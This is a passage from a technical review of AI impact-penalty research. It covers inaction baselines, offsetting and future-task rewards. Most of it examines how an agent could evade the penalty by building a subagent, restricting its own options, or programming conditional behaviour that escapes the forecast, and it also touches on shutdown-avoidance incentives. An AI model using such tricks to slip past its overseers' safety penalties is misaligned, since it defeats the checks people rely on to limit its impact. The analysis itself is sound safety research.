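The forecast at the start includes the pedestrian's death, so the agent is penalized for it when it accelerates. Once the car is moving, hitting her is the default outcome. Suppose the trip is worth 10, the death brings a penalty of 6, and stopping at the light reduces the reward by 0.1. Running the light gives a total of 4. Stopping does not remove the first penalty, so it gives 3.9 under a loss-only measure. It gives −2.1 under an absolute measure, which penalizes the agent a second time because her survival differs from the default. The initial inaction baseline compares the world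 with one in which the car never set off, so stopping gives 9.9 and running the light gives 4.

In a comment on the post, Armstrong took the pedestrian example as evidence that impact measures need information about which changes matter, since killing a person is bad and making a pigeon fly off is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set up, including scaring off a pigeon, and that the deviation measure should determine how much each effect counts. Separating these roles is useful here because even a deviation measure that valued the pedestrian perfectly would not make the stepwise agent brake.

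Another commenter suggested comparing each option with the present moment, when the pedestrian is still alive. Killing her would then be a bigger change than braking. The same comparison would lead the agent to close the door, since the vase is whole when the agent steps outside. Turner replied that this comparison gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid being shut down, because the agent is running now and could keep running. The comparison would also give the agent a reason to save the sushi.

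### Good and bad offsetting

Closing the door and putting a rescued vase back on the belt are both offsetting. According to the post, whether offsetting is desirable depends on whether the effect is part of the task's objective. Taking the vase off the belt is the objective of the belt task, so the agent shouldn't reverse it. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, and it may let in strangers or wind, so the agent should close it afterward.

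The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset in both cases, and the initial inaction baseline keeps it in both. A designer who uses either one has to accept a wrong answer somewhere:

| Baseline | Open door | Vase rescued from the belt | Sushi on the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | agent closes it | stays safe | agent takes it from the person |
| Initial inaction | agent closes it | agent puts it back | agent leaves it alone |
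| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | agent leaves it open | stays safe | agent leaves it alone |

The two belt columns match what agents did in experiments under most of the deviation measures, and the door column follows from the arithmetic above.

Naiff and Goel also use the door to argue that some offsetting is good. Their compromise, which compares whole policies over a short window, handles the door case because an agent that goes out and closes the door within the window receives almost no penalty. But an agent that has just rescued a vase still has a reason to put it back.

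### Leaving the distinction to the task reward

Krakovna prefers to use the initial inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to keep the agent from undoing effects that belong to the task. The designer has to specify those effects anyway, because they are part of what the agent should do.

In the belt example, a reward for each step with the vase intact works only if it is larger than the penalty for the rescue, so the designer needs to know roughly how large the penalty will be. That is easy to estimate for a vase, but for the cancer patient, the difference between a world with her and a world without her probably grows as she goes back to work, moves house or has children. A reward of 1 for each day she is alive protects her only as long as her being alive adds less than 1 a day to the penalty. If it ever adds more, the incentive to reverse the cure returns, possibly years later.

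A reward for every step also gives the agent an incentive to stop people from undoing its work. If the vase's owner decides to throw it away, the agent loses a reward of 1 per step unless it stops her. This incentive comes from the reward, so a proof that the penalty creates no incentive to interfere wouldn't rule it out.

### Restarting, sampling and forecasting at the end

Vika's other proposal was to restart the idle world whenever the agent earns a reward. She corrected a summary in the comments that described this as using the last rewarded state as the baseline, explaining that the idle world has to keep running from that state, one no-op at a time. If it were frozen there, the baseline would be a starting-state baseline with a later start, and the agent would again have a reason to stop clocks.

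The proposal assumes that rewards are sparse and include no shaping terms, which are small extra rewards that guide an agent towards its goal during training. To see why, suppose the designer in the door example adds a shaping reward of 0.01 for stepping outside. The idle world then restarts with the door open. The agent receives the 0.3 penalty for the vase from the forecast at the restart, and a broken vase is the default from then on. Leaving the door open gives 0.71, and closing it gives 0.66 under a loss-only measure, so the agent leaves it open. The shaping reward has turned the method back into a stepwise baseline.

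Real rewards can do the same if an effect has to outlast them. Suppose a robot gets a reward for each of two parcels it carries out of the house, and has to keep the door open until both are outside. The first reward restarts the idle world with the door open, so the robot has no reason to close it after the second parcel.

Sampling a single state from the idle timeline works for the door, because the vase is whole in every state the designer could draw. It works less well when the world changes over that timeline. If the person eats the sushi at step 4 of a 20-step timeline, 20% of the possible baseline states contain the dish. The deviation between a world with the dish and one without it is 0.5, and the agent doesn't know which state was drawn.

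- With an absolute measure, the expected deviation is 0.1 per step if the person eats the sushi and 0.4 if the agent takes it, so the agent leaves it alone. If the person eats it at step 16 instead, the numbers swap and the agent takes it.
- With an undiscounted loss-only measure, taking the dish costs nothing, because the agent could still give it back. The person eating it costs 0.1 at every step, so the agent takes it.

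The initial inaction baseline also needs a forecast at the end of the episode. Suppose the store is two steps away and the wind comes at step 10. The episode ends while the vase is still whole, so leaving the door open gives a total of 1 and closing it gives 0.95. If both worlds are continued from the final state with no-ops, the forecast includes the broken vase, and the total for leaving the door open falls to 0.70. This takes only one forecast per episode, plus one at every restart, whereas the stepwise baseline needs one for each action the agent considers. The forecast still has to reach far enough ahead to include the wind.

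The post's last proposal is the single penalty at the start for the agent's whole policy. A commenter asked how this would help ordinary reinforcement learning, since the penalty depends on everything the agent will do. Krakovna answered that the designer could compare the agent's policy with doing nothing after a random number of steps.

This runs into a version of the original problem. For an agent that chooses one policy at the start and sticks to it, closing the door gives 0.95 and leaving it open gives 0.70. But once the agent is outside, the penalty is in the past, and closing the door would only reduce its remaining reward by 0.05. A Q-learning agent values an action by the rewards that come after it, so it would learn to leave the door open and then receive the penalty of 0.3 on every trip. The method would need a learning algorithm that evaluates whole policies.

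### Rewarding what the agent could do next

The paper on future tasks derives a penalty from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that breaks the vase on its way across the room can't put flowers in it later. The designer doesn't know what the next task will be, so Krakovna and colleagues let its goal be any state of the world, with equal probability. The task with goal state $g$ gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches $g$.

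If $N_g(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy takes from state $s$ to $g$, the value of that task is $V_g(s) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N_g(s)}]$. While the agent works on its current task, it also receives the auxiliary reward

$$\frac{\beta\,D(s)}{|S|}\sum_{g \in S} V_g(s)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, and $\beta$ is the weight. The factor $D$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. This treats $\gamma$ as the probability that the current task continues for another step, so at each step there is a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the next task begins.

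In this form the method has no baseline, and the agent has a reason to keep every option open, including the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a second, imaginary agent that has done nothing since the start. When the future task begins, both agents head for the goal from wherever they are. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the real agent receives the reward only when both are there. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the imaginary one needs $n'$, the value of the task is

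$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}\big]$$

The imaginary agent cannot do a task that requires the dish once the person has eaten it, so the real agent gets nothing for that task even if it has saved the dish. Now suppose a task requires the vase, the imaginary agent is two steps away from completing it, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The task is worth 0.81 if the real agent is at most two steps away and 0.59 if it is five steps away, so being out at the store counts as a small loss even if the door is closed. If the real agent has broken the vase, the task is worth 0.

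If nothing happens by chance, this gives the agent no reason to interfere. The larger of two numbers is at least as large as either, so the agent can never receive more for a task than $\gamma^{n'}$, which is what it receives by doing nothing.

The proof depends on the two agents being in the same state, which chance events can prevent. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Suppose that a task involving the vase is worth 1 if both agents can do it, and that the person behaves independently in the two worlds. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in both worlds with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. If the agent keeps the person out, the probability is 0.9, so the agent has an incentive to interfere. If the same chance events happen in both worlds, the probability is 0.9 whether or not the agent interferes,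 and the incentive disappears. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer this shared-chance comparison but are unsure how to implement it outside a simulator, where the same chance events can't be repeated.

The method does not include the final forecast that the forum post calls for. If the episode ends before the wind comes, the next task starts at once, and an agent two steps from the vase could still reach it in time, so the open door barely reduces the auxiliary reward.

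### What the gridworlds tested

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in Sushi and in environments where the agent's own movements can cause damage. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In Box, the agent can push a box to the right or into a corner. Soko-coin is a variant of the puzzle game Sokoban with two or three boxes and an equal number of coins, and the fastest way to collect the coins pushes boxes into places they can't be moved out of. The table gives the average number per episode of interferences in Sushi and of side effects in the other environments.

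| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
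| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A reward for being able to return to the starting state fails when the task makes returning impossible. Collecting a coin removes it permanently, so the agent loses the reward whatever it does with the boxes. A reward for being able to complete future tasks is still higher if the agent leaves the boxes movable, because some of those tasks involve moving a box.

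The exact version keeps a separate value for each state and estimates the auxiliary reward from a sample of 10 future tasks. The scalable version uses a small network that takes the current state and a goal state and estimates how quickly the agent can get from one to the other. Only the scalable version could run with three boxes, and it still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent without the auxiliary reward.

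In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight using a hidden safety score. In 2020 they tried eight weights between 0.3 and 1,000 and chose the highest at which the agent still earned its full task reward, or at least 90% of it with the network. A designer could use this rule in practice because it needs only the task reward.

The experiments do not test delayed effects. In Vase, Box and Soko-coin, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and the scores with and without the baseline are identical. Krakovna and colleagues did not run the door example as an experiment. They present it as a six-state diagram with an argument, and their experiments do not include an agent with a stepwise baseline.

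Their recommendation to run the baseline from the start of the episode therefore rests on reasoning rather than experiments. In the paper's appendix on the two ways of applying the baseline, they acknowledge that the belt example counts against the recommendation, and reply that the agent can be rewarded in every state where the task is complete. The door argument doesn't really need an experiment, since it only involves adding up a few penalties, but the reply to the belt example does, because it depends on how well designers can write such rewards for tasks with more consequences than a rescued vase.

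### Paying to lose an option

The door and the single penalty at the start both involve an agent whose incentives change after it has acted. A few days after Krakovna's post, Stuart Armstrong described a related problem in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020). He calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict what it can choose later. Such an agent can be exploited, because it can lose reward to its environment and get nothing in return that it would otherwise value.

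The post opens by introducing an argument about the stepwise inaction baseline, but its title refers to the inaction and initial state baselines. The argument covers all three, as long as the deviation measure is attainable utility.

In Armstrong's example, a robot earns a reward the first time it stands on a blue button eight steps away. The only auxiliary reward function rewards standing on a red button. On the direct route, the robot starts seven steps from the red button, comes within three steps of it and ends up seven steps away again. Each step brings a penalty because it changes how quickly the robot could reach the red button. A second route takes 46 steps and goes as far as 30 steps from the red button before coming back.

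Armstrong then lets the robot disable its ability to move south for a number of turns, an action that takes no time. To reach the red button, the robot would have to walk to the square above it, wait until it could move south again and step down. Suppose the earliest it can get there is turn 15. This is true whether it walks towards the blue button or stands still, so the walk brings no penalty.

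With $\gamma = 0.8$, a reward of 4 for the blue button, a penalty weight of 1 and no discounting of the penalties, the totals are:

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | $4\gamma^8 = 0.67$ | $2(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7) = 0.60$ | 0.07 |
| Long route | $4\gamma^{46} \approx 0$ | $2(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{30}) = 0.42$ | −0.42 |
| Block south, then direct route | $4\gamma^8 = 0.67$ | $\gamma^7 - \gamma^{15} = 0.17$ | 0.50 |

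The robot would give up as much as 0.43 for the chance to block itself. It was never going to step on the red button, so the block changes only what it could have done, which is what attainable utility measures.

The same trick works with the other two baselines. Under them, the imaginary robot stays seven steps from the red button, and the real one receives a penalty whenever it is closer. It can avoid the penalty by making sure it could never reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

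One reply to the post accepted the argument and added that the restriction is sometimes welcome. The agent may keep the narrow abilities its task needs and give up more general ones, which is roughly what a designer of impact penalties would want. The reply also corrected Armstrong's remark that an inaction rollout would shrink the penalty by an extra discount. A rollout compares the best achievable value after an action and some waiting with the same value after waiting alone, so no extra discount applies, and rollouts do not make the problem smaller.

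In another reply, a commenter asked how the result can hold when reinforcement learning agents with a reward defined on states and actions are normally time-consistent. This agent is inconsistent because Armstrong places the block outside the environment. If the state records whether the robot can move south, the agent is formally consistent again, but its reward then depends on whether it has restricted itself, which nobody intended.

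Another suggestion was to have something outside the agent calculate the penalty as if the agent still had all its actions. In the button example, this would remove the benefit of blocking south, because the calculation would still treat the red button as close. This works only for restrictions that the calculation can ignore. If the robot locks itself behind a gate that opens on turn 15, the gate is part of the world, and a correct calculation has to include it. A calculation designed to ignore gates would also ignore those that other people had locked.

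## Agents that build another agent and then do nothing

An agent that locks itself behind a gate reduces its penalty by giving up things it could have done, but it gives up very little if something else can do them on its behalf. In February 2020, Armstrong published a series of forum posts about an agent that builds a subagent, a separate agent that keeps acting when the first one does nothing. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* later collected most of the argument in one post. Both inaction baselines describe a world in which the agent does nothing. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing in the actual world too, so the actual world and the baseline can be the same, with the subagent at work in both.

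### A robot with spare parts

Armstrong's example takes place on a small grid. A robot earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps onto a blue button, discounted by $\gamma$ for every turn before then. The only auxiliary reward function gives 1 the first time any robot steps onto a red button. The red button stands in for power, and Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot staying near it has a small chance of escaping into the real world. Three parts lie beside the robot, which can assemble them into a second robot with the same abilities.

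The robot starts eight turns from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes nine turns and passes right next to the red one. A winding corridor takes 28 turns and stays at least eight turns away from the red button until it reaches the blue one. A one-way door just west of the blue button stops the robot from going back towards the red button once it has arrived.

Suppose the penalty uses the initial inaction baseline and counts only gains in attainable utility. In the baseline, the robot stays eight turns from the red button, where the button is worth $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. It is worth 0.9 from one turn away. On the direct route, the penalties for moving from eight turns away to one add up to about 1.7, while the blue button is worth only $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. With a penalty weight above about 0.2, the robot takes the winding corridor, as intended, and earns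 0.05.

But the robot could also assemble the parts and send the second robot down the direct route. If building takes five turns, the second robot presses the blue button on turn 14, which is worth 0.23, and the first robot never leaves its square. This beats taking the corridor whenever building takes fewer than 19 turns, as long as the second robot adds no penalty of its own.

### Why the penalty stops after the building

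In the simplest case, the stepwise baseline without rollouts, the penalty is 0 whenever the agent takes a no-op, because the actual world and the baseline are then identical.

| Turn | First robot's action | Actual world | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | switches the subagent on | subagent on, waiting | subagent off |
| 2 and 3 | no-op | subagent waiting | the same |
| 4 and later | no-op | subagent does whatever its program tells it to | the same |

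In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, an earlier post in the series, Armstrong points out that the choice of deviation measure makes no difference here, because the distance between a state and itself is zero. Even comparing the twenty billion variables of his 2017 proposal would show no difference. The subagent only has to leave its builder able to do nothing. Armstrong adds that in a world with chance events, the penalty would partly measure how random the environment is.

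That leaves the turns spent on building. The robot can get through them without a penalty if it does things in the right order:

1. It assembles the subagent without legs. This doesn't take it any nearer the red button or further away, and a turn spent building delays a walk to the button exactly as much as a turn spent idle.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the builder wants.
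3. It attaches the legs. To calculate attainable utility, the formula assumes that the builder now heads straight for the red button. With a two-turn start, the subagent can neither overtake the builder nor get in its way, so the value doesn't change.

The two-turn wait is enough only because both robots move at the same speed. If the subagent could carry its builder to the red button in four turns, attainable utility would jump from 0.43 to 0.66 and the builder would receive a penalty. Armstrong's more general recipe covers this case by giving the subagent a conditional program. If the builder heads for the red button, the subagent helps or hinders it just enough that the trip still takes eight turns. Once the builder has clearly done something else, the subagent is free to act as it likes. The subagent can also compensate if building it used up resources that the builder needed.

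A subagent could gain more than the red button example suggests. Armstrong's first example, in *Appendix*, has a long corridor lined with teleporters, and a robot that touches one can go anywhere from then on. The penalty keeps the robot two moves from the nearest teleporter, so it zigzags towards its goal, the blue button, without getting closer to a teleporter. The robot then builds a subagent, which walks to a teleporter and jumps straight to the blue button. If the penalty also counts losses, the subagent can promise to teleport to the red button in two turns whenever its builder asks. The builder never asks, but the promise keeps the builder's attainable utility unchanged, and the subagent can even dismantle the builder, leaving only what it needs to make the request.

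Turner welcomed the argument in the comments. He wrote that an agent could stop the formal measurement of its power from tracking its real power, and he called solving this the "primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". He also pointed out that Armstrong had expanded what the agent can do by letting it make requests of a second robot and give that robot programs that depend on past events. Armstrong replied that this follows from being able to manipulate nearby objects. The AUP experiments could not have shown the problem because their gridworlds contained crates, vases and switches but nothing that an agent could program.

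### What a forecast adds

Krakovna replied to Armstrong that he should leave out the version without rollouts, because it misses every delayed effect, with or without a subagent. An inaction rollout includes the subagent. When the agent switches the subagent on, the calculation compares a forecast in which the subagent runs while the agent does nothing with one in which the parts stay on the floor. If the subagent is programmed to smash a vase, the vase breaks in the first forecast, and the agent is penalized immediately, as it is for putting a vase on a conveyor belt.

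Armstrong accepted this and concluded that the stepwise baseline with rollouts becomes an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent. From then on the agent takes only no-ops, so the forecast in which it stays idle matches what actually happens, while the other forecast shows the world without a subagent. A commenter objected that the two baselines differ because the stepwise one restarts from the actual state at every step. That is true in general, but after building the subagent, this agent never does anything that would bring a new penalty.

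The agent still has a little more freedom than under a true initial inaction baseline, because it chooses when to build the subagent and both forecasts already include anything it set in motion before then. Apart from this, how well an inaction baseline can restrict a subagent depends on the deviation measure.

### What the subagent does and what it could do

In the grid example, the subagent takes the direct route and stands next to the red button. It could press the button on the next turn, which would be worth 0.9. But attainable utility measures how soon the first robot could get the button pressed, and that robot is still eight turns away. The value stays at 0.43, so the penalty is 0.

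The general reason is a pair of inequalities. Let $v_R(s, \pi_A, \pi_S)$ be the reward under the auxiliary function $R$ if the agent follows policy $\pi_A$ from state $s$ and the subagent follows $\pi_S$. The subagent's program $\sigma$ fixes how it responds to each policy the agent might follow. If $\pi$ is the policy the agent actually follows, then

$$v_R\big(s, \pi, \sigma(\pi)\big) \;\le\; \max_{\pi_A} v_R\big(s, \pi_A, \sigma(\pi_A)\big) \;\le\; \max_{\pi_A,\,\pi_S} v_R\big(s, \pi_A, \pi_S\big)$$

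The left-hand term is what the two robots will achieve, the middle term is the agent's attainable utility, and the right-hand term is what the two could achieve if both pursued $R$. With the subagent next to the red button, these terms equal 0, 0.43 and 0.9.

A penalty on gains keeps the middle term from rising above its baseline value. This also limits the left-hand term, so the subagent can't press the red button, but it doesn't limit the right-hand term, so the subagent can gain the power to press the button at any time. Armstrong describes this as a change from "don't increase your ability" to "don't do it", which makes attainable utility behave like twenty billion questions.

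Two variations on the grid show how much the penalty still limits the subagent. In the first, the red button lies in the middle of the direct route. A subagent that walked over it would raise the builder's attainable utility from 0.48 to 1 as it approached, because the builder could get the reward by waiting, so the subagent has to take the long way round. In the second, the red button counts only if a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. The subagent can then walk straight across, pausing an extra turn on the button. The builder could not do this itself without a penalty, because its attainable utility includes the option of leaving the button a turn earlier.

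The builder has to give up some control to avoid the penalty on gains. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south" as it passed the red button, the builder could get the button pressed in one turn, and its attainable utility would be 0.9. So the penalty is smaller for a subagent that ignores its builder's orders than for an obedient one.

One fix is to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty. Armstrong objects that this requires a definition of a subagent. The builder could achieve the same thing with a boulder that rolls past the red button and hits the blue one, and it makes no sense to calculate what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south. A subagent with a fixed program is more like the boulder than like an agent with options, although its abilities matter much more if somebody can change the program.

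In some layouts, sending a subagent is the only way to do the task without a penalty. If there is no one-way door, for example, the winding corridor also ends within eight turns of the red button, so every route the first robot could take to the blue button incurs a penalty. In such layouts, raising the penalty weight to make the agent more careful only strengthens its incentive to send a subagent.

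### Penalties on losses

The same inequalities give a better result for a penalty that counts only losses. If the middle term can't fall below its baseline value, the right-hand term can't fall below that value either, so the two robots together always keep at least the abilities the agent had to preserve.

Armstrong illustrates this with a subagent that has no legs. The red button is 15 turns away, so the robot's attainable utility for pressing it is $0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$. The robot has to give its own legs to the subagent and can then no longer reach the button itself. If the subagent ignores the red button, the robot's attainable utility drops to 0. If the subagent presses it, the reward is used up and the attainable utility drops to 0 afterwards, so the robot receives a penalty either way. The robot can avoid the penalty by building a subagent that obeys it, because it could then order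 the subagent onto the red button at any time. In practice, it orders the subagent to the blue one.

Two papers from outside the impact-penalty debate point in a similar direction. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates a car factory in which an agent can build a second assembly line under the control of a subagent, which either stops when the agent signals it or cannot be stopped. An ordinary agent avoided the unstoppable kind because it took into account that petrol cars would lose their value after people pressed a button. A version modified to be indifferent to the button had no preference between the two kinds, and needed a further correction to avoid the unstoppable one. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) adds penalties for losing abilities, such as the ability to make electric cars. According to the paper, such penalties should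 favour subagents that the agent can easily stop or redirect, at least when resources are limited and the future is uncertain.

An absolute penalty, which AUP uses, combines both restrictions. In Armstrong's example, a subagent that holds the only pair of legs must stay within eight squares of the red button, ready to go there on command, but must take a full eight turns to reach it. He compares this to a person who keeps little cash in their pocket but carries a bank card. The pair must stay strong enough to affect the auxiliary rewards, but they can become as strong as they like if the subagent holds back in the right circumstances.

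In the extreme case, the subagent encloses its builder in a box and is built to obey it only in circumstances that will never arise. The subagent is then, in effect, the original agent with a weaker penalty. Armstrong attributes both this case and the robot that gained by blocking its own way south to a broader weakness. If a penalty depends on what an agent could do later, the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future options. Building a subagent lets it restrict them very precisely.

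### Measures about the agent and measures about the world

Armstrong calls a measure indexical if its definition refers to the agent itself, as the word "I" refers to whoever says it. Attainable utility measures how much *this agent* could achieve, and relative reachability depends on which states *this agent* could reach. The twenty billion questions measure depends only on things in the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, so it gives the same result whether the agent or a subagent changes them.

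His comparison of the three, using relative reachability in its loss-only form and attainable utility in its absolute form, comes out like this:

| Measure | Refers to | Can the agent build a subagent? | Stepwise baseline, no rollouts | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | the world | yes | subagent escapes the penalty | penalty holds |
| Relative reachability | the agent | yes | subagent escapes the penalty | penalty holds |
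| Attainable utility | the agent | probably | subagent escapes the penalty | subagent mostly escapes it |

The table shows that the baseline and the measure fail for separate reasons. If the agent and its baseline are always in the same state, even a world-referring measure can't help, and removing the subagent from the baseline doesn't help when the measure ignores what the subagent could do. This supports Krakovna's remark, which prompted the post on stepwise inaction, that Armstrong had at first blamed the measures for a problem that came partly from the baseline.

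Armstrong thinks a subagent undermines the purpose of attainable utility more than that of relative reachability, because attainable utility aims to limit an agent's power, while relative reachability aims to preserve its options. This is fair, but relative reachability is less affected because its loss-only penalty doesn't stop an agent from gaining power even without a subagent, as the agents that disabled their off switches showed.

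A world-referring measure does not rule out building the subagent either. Twenty billion questions, for example, gives no penalty for building it until the subagent changes one of the variables the measure tracks. Whether the measure restrains a powerful subagent still depends on how diverse those variables are.

### Krakovna's objections

In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna disputed that building a subagent avoids the penalty when the forecasts include the subagent's actions. She said the subagent in Armstrong's first example went unpenalized because the auxiliary function rewarded only the agent's own presence on the red button, and because the subagent never went there anyway. If a press by any robot counted and the subagent pressed the button, the forecast would include that press and there would be a penalty. In the illustrated post, a press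 by any robot does count, but the subagent still avoids the penalty by staying off the button.

Her general answer was that the agent can avoid the penalty only by building subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary rewards, so the designer should choose rewards that any subagent would achieve. One example would be a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the agent built the subagent. The forecast of doing nothing stays in that state unless there is a subagent, in which case it leaves at least once.

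Armstrong replied that the proposal required a definition of a subagent, which he considers an unsolved and possibly unsolvable problem. He also argued that it isn't enough for building a subagent to incur *some* penalty. Doing nothing forever will always incur less, but designers want the agent to act, so they will set the penalty weight low enough to allow that. Once the subagent exists, the penalty stays at 0, and an intelligent subagent can control the auxiliary rewards far more precisely than a clumsier plan could. So building one might be the lowest-penalty way to get anything done.

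Krakovna seems right about the first reply. Her reward only requires the designer to identify the starting state, and a longer list could cover vases, doors and bank balances without mentioning agents. But the second reply counts against her example. Taking one step left also leaves the starting state, so the extra reward adds a similar one-off penalty to every plan except standing still. It penalizes building a subagent more than inaction, but not more than walking to the blue button. The designer needs auxiliary rewards that a harmful subagent would trigger and a harmless plan would not, and finding these is close to the original problem of listing side effects.

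Krakovna agreed that the comparison with other plans matters, and gave a reason why building a subagent might score better. On the winding road, the stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes steering at every bend, for a total of 41 over a hundred bends in the earlier example. If the agent switches on an autopilot and then does nothing, it receives a total penalty of at most 1, because the forecast after that action shows a car that stays on the road. She called this a general defect of inaction rollouts that needs fixing. For driving, the autopilot is a sensible way to avoid an unreasonable penalty, but an agent would have the same reason to hand the job to a subagent whose other behavior the auxiliary rewards don't capture.

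Neither side settled how large the penalty would be in a realistic case. Krakovna claims that the penalty will reflect any impact the subagent causes, but this holds only for impact that shows up in the auxiliary rewards. Armstrong claims that an intelligent agent could find a subagent to satisfy many restrictions at once, based on the examples he found and the lack of a proof that it is impossible. More auxiliary functions mean more restrictions, but the agent also has more ways to build a subagent.

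A contributor to a newsletter that summarized the first post raised a related doubt about whether the subagent can freely weaken its builder to balance the penalty, since doing so should itself bring a large penalty unless the builder can recover. Armstrong's result on losses is partly consistent with this doubt. The subagent can't simply disable its builder, but it can disable the builder and then promise to act for it.

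### A subagent that checks whether the forecast is true

A forecast describes what the agent would do, and a subagent can behave differently when the agent does something else. Armstrong develops this in *(In)action rollouts*, where the forecast follows some policy $\pi_0$, such as driving carefully along the road, instead of a string of no-ops. The builder gives the subagent two rules:

- As long as the builder follows $\pi_0$, preserve its attainable utility.
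- As soon as it does anything else, do as you please.

Both forecasts assume that the builder follows $\pi_0$, so attainable utility is the same in each and the penalty for building is 0. The builder then does nothing, which incurs no penalty because the baseline action is still a no-op. Doing nothing departs from $\pi_0$, so the subagent is no longer restricted.

This is a serious problem for designers who want to replace the no-op in the forecast with something more sensible, as Lindner and colleagues recommended. Armstrong advises using the same policy, $\pi_0$, for both the baseline action and the rest of the forecast. The agent can then avoid further penalties only by following $\pi_0$, which is exactly what the forecast assumes, so the subagent never gets its signal. The result is again an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent is built, with $\pi_0$ in place of doing nothing.

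If the builder does nothing (a no-op) in both the forecast and reality, the subagent can't tell them apart. Armstrong at first thought that the builder could signal with a nearly harmless action, such as spinning on the spot. A commenter pointed out that the penalty compares the spin with a no-op, and the subagent goes wherever it likes only in the forecast that follows the spin. Armstrong corrected the illustrated post. He had suggested a similar signal with a tiny penalty in the comments on the rollouts post, and the same objection seems to apply there, at least when the subagent's freedom would affect an auxiliary reward.

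Even with no-ops, the formula's forecast differs from what the builder really does. To calculate attainable utility, the formula assumes that the builder idles for some turns and then switches to pursuing an auxiliary reward $R$, but the real builder never switches. The subagent can therefore prepare a response to the switch that keeps the attainable utility at its baseline level, and otherwise act within the weaker limit on its actual behavior. Krakovna doubted that a subagent could match the baseline for every auxiliary reward and every number of idle turns unless it did nothing at all. Armstrong answered that it only has to match the baseline in situations that will never occur, and that the difficulty depends on how soon it can detect the switch. If it can't detect the switch immediately, it must keep enough control to raise or lower many rewards.

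Armstrong concluded from this that the penalty favours a subagent that quickly gains control over the auxiliary rewards. Krakovna asked for a worked example, and he agreed that he should provide one. The illustrated post gives one for a single red button, but it doesn't show a subagent balancing dozens of auxiliary rewards at once, which is what she had doubts about.

Averaging over the forecast makes the subagent's job easier. The rollout formula compares only the totals of the two forecasts, so a subagent could make its builder weaker early on and stronger later without changing the total. Armstrong describes a stricter version that prevents this by comparing the forecasts turn by turn and adding up the differences. Even then, the subagent can still respond to a switch that never happens.

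### Repairs and later work

Some proposed repairs would change the penalty itself. One commenter on the illustrated post traced the loophole to the term for doing nothing, $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, and asked what would happen without it. The agent would have a reason to stop people from getting better at achieving $R_i$, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from subagents. The commenter concluded that a robust measure would have to include something like the rules people use to assign responsibility, for example when a couple's young son breaks a vase. Turner disagreed. He thought simple measures already scaled well to complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction.

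Turner tried using the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary function. A subagent can hold the builder's access to a red button constant while it grows powerful, but it is harder to hold the builder's access to the blue button constant while pressing the blue button. Armstrong found a way around this too. Suppose the subagent needs nine turns to reach the blue button, and the builder can finish it on turn 5, or on turn 6 if it pauses. The builder programs the subagent to wait a turn if it is ready on time and to start at once if it is late. The subagent presses the blue button on turn 15 in both cases, so no building step is worth more than a no-op, and the penalty is 0. The trick delays the reward by one turn. Turner granted the point about agents that restrict themselves, though he expected a better design to deal with it. Using the task reward would also give up protection against side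 effects, since a broken vase rarely affects an agent's ability to do an unrelated task.

Work on this strategy has so far been mostly drawings and proofs. No experiment seems to have tested whether a trained agent would discover it, how much it would reduce the agent's penalty, or whether rollouts would prevent it. The more recent experiments by Tong and colleagues and by Overman and Bayati measure other things. A system in which overseers score actions would catch the strategy only if an overseer noticed that a piece of code was going to act on its own.

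Work on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, has dealt with subagents more directly. It usually requires that any agent a corrigible agent creates also be corrigible. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds a penalty for creating agents that don't pass this property on to the agents they create. It also lets the agent reject updates to its subagents as well as to itself, so that creating corrigible subagents doesn't put it at a disadvantage. The analysis assumes a known set of actions that create the wrong kind of agent. This amounts to having the definition that Armstrong thought nobody could write down, so the method shows what a designer could do with such a definition but not how to get one.

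Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), keeps a version of AUP with the stepwise baseline but uses the no-op only as a point of comparison inside the penalty. The agent can act, propose an action and wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off, so it can't choose the one action whose penalty is zero by definition. The penalty also compares features of the world, such as whether the off switch works, instead of what the agent could achieve, which removes the advantage of restricting itself. For agents that create other agents over many steps, Nayebi claims a bound on the probability of a safety violation, provided the agent learns each part of its objective with small errors and plans almost optimally.

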